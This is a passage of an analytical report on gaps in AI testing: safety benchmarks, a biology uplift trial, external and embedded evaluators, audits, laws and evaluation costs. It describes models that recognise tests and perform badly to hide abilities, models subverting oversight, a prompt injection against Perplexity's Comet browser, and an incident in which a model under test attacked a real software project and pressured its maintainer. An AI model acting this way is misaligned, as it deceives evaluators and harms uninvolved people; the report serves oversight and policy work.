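The scores measure written commitments, and a company may test far more than its framework mentions, or less. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. The ranking has weaknesses too. SaferAI, the organisation behind the review, helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the assessment closed.

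### 210 benchmarks made for safety

Bench-2-CoP mostly examined general tests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks designed for safety and sorted them by how well people already understood the risk.

| What the benchmark looks for | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Known risks with predefined triggers | 170 (81%) |
| New forms of risks that people already expect | 33 (16%) |
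| Problems known elsewhere in machine learning but rarely treated as safety risks | 5 (2%) |
| Risks that nobody had foreseen | 2 (1%) |

The imbalance arises partly because someone has to write a benchmark's questions and scoring rule beforehand, which is hard to do for an unforeseen risk. A developer with a full set of benchmark scores therefore still needs testers who are free to explore, but the 81 percent figure doesn't mean that people should write fewer benchmarks for known risks. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks document their blind spots.

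Most of the benchmarks also don't measure how bad a failure would be. Yu and colleagues found that 166 rely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of harm, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Many of these tests would give the same score to a model that reveals how to pick a lock and one that reveals how to make a nerve agent.

The paper suggests adjusting results for how often people make each kind of request. The adjustment multiplies the share of harmful prompts that a model did not refuse by the share of such requests among real queries. This applies the traffic weighting described earlier to failures. Yu and colleagues illustrate it with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, but two of their four results don't match their own inputs.

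| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Unrefused requests per million queries, as published | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 10 | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 70 | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 11,500 | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 1,200 | 9,014 |

After correction, sexual content replaces violence as the largest category. The general point still holds, because refusal rates between 81 and 98 percent turn into estimates that differ by a factor of about 800. Severe risks would also need to be weighted by harm, since requests for help with a biological weapon are presumably very rare.

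### From a biology quiz to a laboratory

A model that answers virology questions well might help a beginner do dangerous work, or the beginner might fail for lack of practical skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The best models had already outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but earlier hands-on studies had been short or had involved ten people or fewer.

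The team recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks. Three of the tasks formed the main sequence, which represented the work of making a virus from its genetic code. Participants received no instructions for the tasks and had to choose the right materials from a list that included useless ones.

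| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the main sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the main result could easily be due to chance, but AI seemed to help with parts of the work. More people in the AI group reached 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. AI helped less with assembling DNA, where the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

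The trial gives limited reassurance because so few people finished. By a standard approximation, a trial of this size would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from about 7 to 20 percent, so it could easily miss a doubling. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. A modest increase could still matter if many people tried, or if a failed attempt taught them enough to succeed later.

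The trial also tested only beginners and models from mid-2025. A trained biologist might know which of the model's suggestions to ignore, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. The trial would have taken almost 24,000 hours of participants' time at full attendance, so nobody will repeat it for every new model.

Like medical exam questions, the quiz can still serve as a first filter, provided the testers try hard to draw out what the model knows. A high score doesn't guarantee that the model would help beginners much, but a cautious developer would respond by studying people using the model and adding safeguards in the meantime.

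### When a model recognises the test

All of these tests depend on the model behaving as it would in real use. A model that recognises a test could deliberately perform badly to hide an ability, or behave well to hide a harmful tendency. The Code's list of possible sources of risk includes a model's ability to tell when it is being evaluated, and the Code requires developers to minimise the chance that a model deceives its testers. Bench-2-CoP found 11 questions on self-reasoning, the category that includes this ability, but all of them come from TruthfulQA and test whether a model knows the limits of its knowledge.

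The rule of three shows how much evidence can be lost when a model recognises tests. Suppose a model completes 1,000 trials without a harmful act. The rule would normally put its failure rate below 0.3 percent. If the model recognised 800 of the trials as tests and would have behaved well in those whatever its usual tendencies, only the other 200 count, and the upper limit rises to 1.5 percent. If it recognised 950, the limit is 6 percent. If it recognised all of them, the trials put no limit on how often it would cause harm when it believed the situation was real.

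Testers rarely know which of these cases applies. A model may write in its reasoning that a scenario looks artificial, but it may also recognise this without writing it down. A model that recognises a test may also behave worse. For example, it may take a forbidden action because it believes that nothing in the test is real, and the result would then overstate the danger.

Regulators are paying attention to the problem. Uuk reports that the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 also covered reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Testers can make scenarios more realistic, for example by building them from records of actual use. Studies with people have an advantage here, because the messages come from someone with a real problem. A beginner who asks a model why the cells in a dish have died will send much the same message whether or not they are in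 a trial.

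## Outside testing of AI agents and frontier models

Some AI agents can fill in web forms, change files or update a company's customer records without asking anyone first. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, compiles public information on 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. It has 45 fields for each agent, eight of which concern safety, such as whether outsiders have tested the agent. Across the 30 agents, 135 of the 240 safety fields (56 percent) had no public information, compared with about 8 percent of the other fields.

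| Type of agent | Example | Agents | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | ChatGPT Agent | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser | Perplexity Comet | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business workflow | Microsoft Copilot Studio | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

The developers of 25 agents had published no internal safety results. Staufer and colleagues found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents, and found such tests documented only for Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming agent Codex. Some information had too little detail to be of much use. HubSpot, for example, had a security firm try to break into its Breeze agents but published neither the methods nor the results.

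One of the eight safety fields records known incidents, and an empty entry there may mean that the agent has had none. Eight agents had known incidents or reported security concerns, so this could explain up to 22 of the 135 empty entries. Without that field, more than half of the safety entries would still be empty.

### Why a tested model can make an untested agent

Nearly all of the 30 agents run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, which its developer tests before release. But an agent also has instructions, a memory, tools and rules about when to ask for permission, often added by another company. For example, a chatbot asked how to end a contract with a late supplier might draft a letter. If a company connects the same model to its email and runs it whenever a delivery is late, the model may send that letter to a supplier whose goods are already in the warehouse, an error that a test of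 its drafting would not reveal.

Browser agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a stranger hides instructions for the agent in a web page it reads. In 2025, security researchers found that Perplexity's Comet could treat text on a malicious page as commands. Comet is among the most autonomous agents in the Index, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of it as an agent and no third-party test.

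It is unclear who should test agents that businesses put together themselves. HubSpot's customers choose what their Breeze agents do and whether an action needs approval, and OpenAI supplies the model. HubSpot can't foresee every use, so only the customer can test the finished agent under its own conditions. But the customer can't inspect the model, and a small business is unlikely to have anyone who knows how to test the agent.

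Model developers were also slow to test agents as agents. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and prompted them as a user with a question would. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for only four systems: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

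The reliance on three model families makes some of the work easier, because a flaw that an evaluator finds in one model may affect every agent built on it. But the evaluator can't tell which of those agents have tools that would make the flaw dangerous.

### What an empty field means

Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" where they found no public information and "None" only where they could confirm that something didn't exist. They used public sources, mostly in English and Mandarin, and did not test any agents. A company may have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private, perhaps to avoid showing attackers its weak points. The team also recorded only tests of the agent, not tests of the model it runs on.

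The companies had four weeks to correct their entries. About 23 percent replied, and only four companies sent substantive comments. A company with good results had a reason to mention them, so the low response rate is evidence that many had few good results to report, but it is weak evidence because an email from a university is easy to ignore.

### Who tests frontier models

Frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, get more outside testing than most agents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested them since November 2023 in areas that matter for national security and public safety, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A founder of the US government's testing effort writes in *AI systems are getting more powerful*, published by Tech Policy Press, that the original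 team needed to work inside and alongside the AI companies but had neither the funding nor the access. Singapore's institute has led joint tests in several languages, and the EU's AI Office can demand access to a model under the AI Act.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) shows how one developer divided the work among at least nine outside testers. Two government institutes tested for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. SecureBio tested for biological risks, Apollo Research for covert and deceptive actions, and the non-profit METR for sabotage, self-replication and the ability to automate AI research. Others tried to get past the model's safeguards. The testers could publish independently, but the developer reviewed the text first and could remove parts of it. Academics mostly test publicly available models, so their results tend to come after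 release.

Outside evaluators have had uneven access to models before release. A blog post, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, reports that METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and then seemed to have no special access for some time. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4. Both accounts can be true, since a company can give access to some evaluators and not others.

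Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side", an interviewee says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may worry about getting access to the company's next model.

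Late access also limits what evaluators can find. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outsiders often received the final version of a model shortly before its release. By then, the developer's staff may have been using it for months, during which it could have done damage inside the company. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model, and evaluators can't check those procedures by sending the model prompts.

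In early 2026, METR assessed several AI companies instead of individual models, as described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR could disclose only the private information that each company approved. METR intends the exercise to be repeatable at regular intervals.

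### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices with roughly the same access as an employee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive such access. OpenAI reached agreements with four organisations in November. The table compares the three arrangements whose published terms are clearest.

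| Evaluator and company | People and time | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic can require redaction of certain sensitive findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
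| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |

Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stresses Anthropic's power to require redactions. These reports are compatible, because METR could publish its conclusion that a risk is high but have to leave out some of the evidence. Readers would then have to take METR's word for it.

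Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is unusually open about the terms of its access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. It covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace, but otherwise pays Transluce nothing. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, including results on internal models that the public won't see.

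Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also treats the right to explain the limits of its work as essential. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Apollo can also report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The other two agreements are with METR, which will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

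More than 100 researchers and practitioners had tried to set a higher standard beforehand in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They called for evaluators to have full editorial control, no payment that depends on their findings and no other significant business with the company, and for several evaluation organisations to work at each developer. OpenAI's four agreements meet the last condition, but a ban on publishing results about internal models is hard to reconcile with full editorial control.

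### What evaluation reports leave out

A reader can judge a test better if the report states how much access and time the testers had. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders. It scored nine aspects of each report from 0 (absent) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity, which covers how the evaluators were chosen and paid.

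Only seven of the 20 reports gave any information on access, and none did so comprehensively. Three gave some information on how people were selected or on conflicts of interest, but this was usually about the people whose performance was compared with the model's, not the evaluators. No report stated when its results would go out of date, for example after the model was trained further.

Reports by outsiders were only slightly better than those by developers. By the paper's scores, the seven from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes average 0.97, and the 13 from developers average 0.80. None of the seven scored above 0 for integrity. This comparison is fairer than the one in Reuel and colleagues' study of social impacts, because every report is scored on all nine aspects, but 20 reports are a small sample and the scale is coarse. A low score also doesn't mean the test was bad,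 because the team assessed only the reporting.

Few rules require better reports. Of the 21 laws, company policies and other governance documents that the team examined, eight call for disclosures about integrity and two call for disclosures about access. Transluce plans to follow a reporting standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and its published terms already cover several points that the older reports left unclear.

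### Whether companies act on the findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined whether AI companies responded to published findings. The researchers collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. They classed 211 as adverse findings that might point to a safety hazard, and 179 of those met their criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86 percent), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

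A company counted as having responded only if it documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard, and publicly credited the finding. A developer that quietly fixed a problem would count as not having responded, so the 25 documented responses are a lower limit. If companies had quietly fixed half of the other 154 problems, the true response rate would be 57 percent instead of 14. An outsider can't tell which figure is closer to the truth, and a customer who wants to know whether a reported flaw still exists would have to test for it again.

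Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. The Belfer researchers contrast this with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, where oversight bodies have more formal ways to follow up on problems. They recommend similar procedures for AI, including checks that companies have made the fixes they said they would make.

Stephen Casper co-wrote the Belfer study, the AI Agent Index, *Audit Cards* and the paper by Charnock and colleagues. The four studies use different data, but Casper has long argued for deeper outside access, so a count by people with other views would be useful.

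### New laws and promises

Until recently, developers could decide for themselves whether to let anyone in. Three US states and the White House have started to change that.

| Measure | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections, incident reports within 15 days | Independent audits |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Independent audits; developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less |
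| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Annual independent audits of large frontier developers, from 2028 | Audits in the first year; smaller developers |
| White House Accord, signed in September 2026 | Outside auditors and internal safety teams at six companies by 31 December 2026 | Legal force; other companies |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the state laws, and the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits. The California and New York laws require developers to publish how they plan to manage risks, but don't require an independent check. The incident reports required by these laws add some monitoring of systems in use, but only of failures that somebody notices.

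Audits vary in how much they add. An auditor might confirm that a developer followed its own safety framework without running any new tests, and these frameworks are often thin. The FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal bill, would go further by having outside experts evaluate whether the frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds (Fortune, 2026).

The Accord is the quickest and loosest of these measures. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) names the six companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the auditors may start work before there are standards to apply. Anthropic describes the pledge as a partnership with outside "auditors or evaluators". OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of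 keeping that pledge, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If OpenAI is right, short pilots with narrow access can satisfy the Accord.

These measures also concentrate on companies that already do some of the best-documented testing. The six companies in the Accord make only 10 of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index, but those 10 include all three products with documented third-party tests. The state laws target developers of frontier models, so they would probably not cover a company that builds agents on another company's model. For most of the agents with empty safety fields, the measures would therefore do little beyond improving tests of the underlying models.

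### What auditors could verify

The main objection in Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is that a team with a desk, a laptop and a company badge still needs a test that can tell a safe model from an unsafe one. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains why such tests are scarce for the risk of losing control of AI. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine its developers, and it is hard to tell whether a model scores well only because training has taught it to do well on the tests. Companies also rarely make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, whereas a financial auditor can check a company's accounts because accountants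 have agreed on what the figures should mean.

In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research proposes a partial solution in which evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. At OpenAI, for example, it will examine the claim that models have not tried to subvert oversight during internal use. One clear case in the records would refute this claim. Finding none would be weaker evidence in its favour, because the team might have searched too few records or failed to recognise a well-hidden attempt.

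The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed audits could overlook the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. This danger is greatest if a company can advertise passing an audit without saying what the auditor examined.

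Companies have reasons for limiting what evaluators see and publish. Anthropic says some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over publication to protect their trade secrets. They also worried that evaluators could take what they learned to a rival. Measures under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

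Some of these fears are reasonable, since a stolen model or a published weakness could do real damage. RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), based on work with 39 experts, matches security risks to different kinds of access, so that a company need not treat someone who only sends prompts the same as someone who can copy the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators must also keep some test questions private, because a developer that saw them could, deliberately or not, train its model on the answers.

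Cases are harder when the evidence itself is secret. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends the arrangement used in other industries, where auditors see confidential material and publish only conclusions that outsiders can rely on. Cotra objects that a field can't develop safety standards from opaque judgments. Both positions have merit, but Cotra's is stronger for now, because confidential audits work best where the methods are well established. For loss of control, other researchers still need to see the evidence to find out which methods work.

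### When a test affects outsiders

Realistic tests can also harm uninvolved people. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. The model attacked a real software project and pressured its maintainer. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

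The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked no less often, although it often answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. A test that relied on questions would therefore have given a reassuring result. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may disappear in real use.

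Unlike the volunteers in a user study, the software maintainer had not agreed to take part. Testers could prevent such incidents by giving the model only copies of real websites, or by having a person approve every action that could affect an outsider. Both precautions make the test less realistic, and copied websites may make it easier for the model to tell that it is being tested. The precautions are still worth taking when a model's safeguards are switched off, because testers can repeat a flawed experiment but can't undo an attack on a stranger.

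## Why some checks are common and others rare

No single cause explains the gaps in all seven cases. Commercial and academic incentives fit the most cases, and the law explains much about how medical devices are tested. Cost and difficulty explain less than one might expect.

The table's last column shows which kind of gap seems to matter most in each case: no test exists, a test exists but was not run, the result was not published, or the result is a poor guide to real use.

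| Case | Reference list | Who counted | Tested most | Tested least | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chatbots | Types of study | Chen and colleagues | Exam questions and invented patients | Care of real patients | Poor guide to use |
| Medical devices | 1,357 authorised devices | Abulibdeh and colleagues | Diagnostic accuracy | Patient outcomes | Test not run |
| Legal work | Seven abilities | Hou and colleagues | Classification | Arithmetic and legal concepts | No test |
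| Paid work | 23 job families, 41 activities | Wang and colleagues | Programming | Legal work, dealing with people | No test |
| Social impacts | Seven dimensions | Reuel and colleagues | Sensitive content | Data and moderation labor | Result not published |
| Severe risks | 22 capabilities and propensities | Prandi and colleagues | Hallucination | Evading oversight, self-replication | Result not published |
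| AI agents | Eight safety fields for 30 agents | Staufer and colleagues | Chat agents | Business workflow agents | Result not published |

The last column is a judgement because public documents often don't show whether a developer ran a test. Severe risks could also go under "no test", since researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of a model.

### Answers that are easy to score

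Wang and colleagues attribute the focus on programming largely to "methodological convenience". Benchmark builders favour fields where they can easily describe the task and check the result. The most tested items in paid work, medicine and law fit this explanation. A computer can test a repaired program by running it, and an answer key is enough to mark a licensing exam or a question about the type of a contract clause.

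Ease of measurement doesn't explain which checks are common for social impacts or medical devices. Developers report less on electricity use and hourly pay, which are plain numbers, than on sensitive content, where people disagree about what is offensive. Whether a patient died is among the easiest results to score, yet 28 of the 34 device trials had diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for health as their main result.

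Scoring open-ended work is also becoming less of an obstacle because a language model can apply detailed marking criteria, though experts have to be paid to write them. *PRBench* (2025) uses this method for law and finance, and Harvey's legal benchmark has more than 100,000 such criteria.

### What checks cost

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), Ndzomga used the same project's data to calculate the cost of testing one agent. A Hugging Face community article, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), collects figures for larger tests.

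| Check | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, 50 software repairs (median) | $163 | Ndzomga |
| One agent, a whole set of agent benchmarks (median) | about $800 | Ndzomga |
| One agent, 165 general tasks (most expensive run) | $2,829 | Ndzomga |
| One agent, replicating 20 research papers | about $9,500 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
| Nine models on nine benchmarks | about $40,000 | Kapoor and colleagues |
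| The same with eight runs of everything | about $320,000 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |

These figures are rough. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) reports that the project's published costs differ by a factor of up to 11.7 from estimates based on the amount of text processed. But other sources give costs of a similar size. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars, and a version of SWE-bench with images costs more than $2,200 to run with the most expensive model.

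Repeated runs matter because agents are inconsistent. The Hugging Face article cites a customer service benchmark on which an agent's success rate can fall from 60 percent in a single run to 25 percent when it has to succeed eight times in a row. An evaluator who can afford only one run would miss that drop.

Expert work costs more than computing. *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, had 71 experts help review 1,051 candidate tasks with 32,274 marking criteria, and 406 tasks made the final version. *ProfBench* (2025) has only 80 tasks, and explains that such tests stay small because each task takes a long time and suitable professionals are hard to recruit. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks that take a professional about seven hours each. Doing every task once would take about 9,240 hours and cost about $924,000, assuming $100 an hour.

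The cost of a trial depends mostly on its size and on what participants have to do. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* found 19 randomised trials of AI in primary care, with a median of 335 participants. The biology trial with 153 beginners would have taken almost 24,000 hours of their time at full attendance. At an assumed $15 an hour, that comes to about $360,000 before laboratory costs. By contrast, the British study of medical chatbots paid its 1,298 participants about £2,900 in total. That is less than half the cost of having one agent replicate 20 research papers, although the £2,900 excludes the researchers' salaries.

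Cost is therefore a good explanation for why universities and non-profits rarely test agents thoroughly, but not for gaps in developers' own testing. The Hugging Face article puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million. The $320,000 for eight full runs would cover nine models and still be less than 1 percent of that.

Cost also can't explain the 1,704 exam-style studies of medical models. If each took one researcher a week, together they took more than 30 years of work. That would have been enough for several large studies with patients, but the work was divided among many small teams, and none of them could have run such a study alone.

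### Access to private data and systems

Some facts, such as what data labellers earned, are available mainly inside companies, which helps explain why third-party reporting on labor is largely absent. Medical records are also hard to get, and the MedHELM team used them in 12 of the 13 new tests it had to make.

Lack of access is a weaker explanation for gaps in testing how products behave. Security researchers outside Perplexity found a serious flaw in its Comet browser, so other outsiders could have tested it too. Afane and colleagues tested Westlaw and Lexis without the vendors' help. Outsiders have also published 101 results on sensitive content for Anthropic's models, even though nobody outside the company can download those models without permission.

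Which models outsiders test seems to depend heavily on popularity. Reuel and colleagues found the most third-party results for American models, followed by Chinese ones. They think popularity explains this, although reliable usage figures for closed models are rare. Less prominent models get little scrutiny, even when they are easy to obtain.

### Incentives in companies and universities

Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 studies from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmark practice. They describe benchmark scores as a marketing tool that companies use to attract customers and investors. Many benchmarks come from industry and concentrate on tasks with high potential economic reward. Companies can evidently find money for a test when the result helps to sell the product. By one estimate they cite, OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands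 of dollars on computing to get a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI.

Academic incentives also narrow the range of tests that researchers use. They are expected to show results on the dominant benchmarks, even where a more specific test would suit the problem better. A benchmark can become standard simply because it was released with a model that became popular. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of 3,765 benchmarks, only a small minority of which were widely adopted, so a test written to fill a gap may go unused.

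The review started from well-cited critical papers and followed their references and citations, so it can show which problems researchers have described but not how common those problems are.

Incentives explain well which checks are common in medicine. A small study of exam questions is quick to do and publish, and needs no patients. For device makers, Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors value start-ups much more for getting FDA clearance than for evidence that patients benefit. Insurers reinforce this by covering cleared devices whether or not such evidence exists. Abulibdeh and colleagues didn't try to measure how much each of these pressures matters.

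The fall in environmental reporting is the best evidence that incentives explain why some checks are rare. Developers had reported these figures before, so difficulty can't be the reason they stopped.

Incentives explain less well which kinds of paid work get tested. Management is among the most valuable fields in the American economy, yet it makes up only 1.4 percent of the benchmark examples that Wang and colleagues sorted. If testing depended on money alone, there should be many more tests of management. Companies also pay for tests of biological risk that few customers would ask for. Counting the fear of scandal or regulation as an incentive too would make the explanation so broad that it would fit almost any pattern.

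Nobody is responsible for testing everything that could be tested. Burden and colleagues found that researchers mostly want to understand AI systems, companies want to know whether a product is good enough to use or sell, and regulators want assurance that it is safe and legal. These groups often work separately and use the same terms differently. A developer may run a "capability evaluation" to see whether a model is dangerous, while a business may run one to see whether the model can take over a task.

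### Models replaced before a study ends

Frontier developers release new systems every six months, according to an August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press by a founder of the US government's testing effort who now runs an AI company. The Kenyan trial took about 14 months from its first patient to its results, or more than two release cycles. The Swedish mammography trial took almost five years, or nearly ten cycles. Kapoor and colleagues found that even a benchmark could take a person a week to set up, and weeks to run if the tasks ran one after another. Their software cut both to hours.

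Language models change quickly, which is a good reason for the shortage of trials on them. It doesn't explain the shortage of device trials, because many devices change more slowly. The program in the Swedish trial, for example, has gone from version 1.7 to 2.1. Rapid change doesn't justify missing environmental figures either, since the electricity used to train a model doesn't change when a newer one comes out.

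Fast progress also wears out benchmarks. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together, near the top of what anyone has achieved, that it can no longer separate them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 text benchmarks with an index that runs from 0 to 1:

$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $s_1$ is the best score, $s_5$ is the fifth best, and $SE$ is the standard error of the difference between them, a measure of how much that difference could vary by chance. If the top five models have almost the same score, $S$ is close to 1. The team found high saturation (an index of at least 0.7) in 29 of the 60 benchmarks. The share was 42.9 percent among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5 percent among those more than five years old, but this rise with age was not statistically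 significant.

The count of 29 is probably too high. Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error as if each test had only the square root of its number of questions, to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results. Suppose the best model scores 90 percent on a 1,000-question test and the fifth best scores 86 percent. The index is then 0.79, so the test counts as saturated. But by the usual formula, the gap is 2.8 standard errors, enough to tell the two models apart. The team acknowledges that the index can also be high when all the top models do equally badly.

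Many benchmarks saturate within two years, meaning they are no longer useful for comparing the best models. Researchers often respond by writing a harder test of the same ability. This keeps the comparison going, but it uses time that could have gone into testing abilities that have no test. Saturation isn't always a problem, because if the test was sound, it may mean that models have mastered the task.

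### What the law requires

Makers of new drugs must show in clinical trials that their drugs are safe and effective before selling them in the United States. Most makers of AI medical devices only have to show that their product is equivalent to an older one. Both industries work with hospitals and patients, and trials are expensive for both, but only drug makers run them routinely. The comparison is imperfect because a successful drug may earn far more than a piece of software. Still, device makers mostly test accuracy, which is what the FDA asks for.

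In interviews with Reuel and colleagues, developers' employees also named regulation and compliance among the main reasons to run social impact evaluations. No law required the Kenyan trial, but such trials are rare.

Much of the testing that exists, including the most common kinds, came about without a legal requirement. No law made researchers publish 1,704 exam-style studies or write so many programming benchmarks. Environmental reporting was at its best in 2022, three years before the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect. A legal duty can still make companies run a test they would otherwise skip.

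### When narrow coverage makes sense

Uneven coverage can be sensible. Testing every item on a list equally would waste money on rare and harmless uses, so tests should go where use and harm are concentrated. On this view, a low coverage figure may result from good priorities.

Several cases partly fit the explanation that testing goes where risk or use is greatest. Outside evaluators concentrate on the most capable models, and most companies monitor a few catastrophic risks under their safety frameworks. The FDA requires more evidence for high-risk devices than for other devices. In law, the six most common uses of AI are all paperwork, which existing benchmarks test well. The focus on programming could also fit if programmers are the heaviest users of AI agents, even though computing accounts for only 7.6 percent of American jobs.

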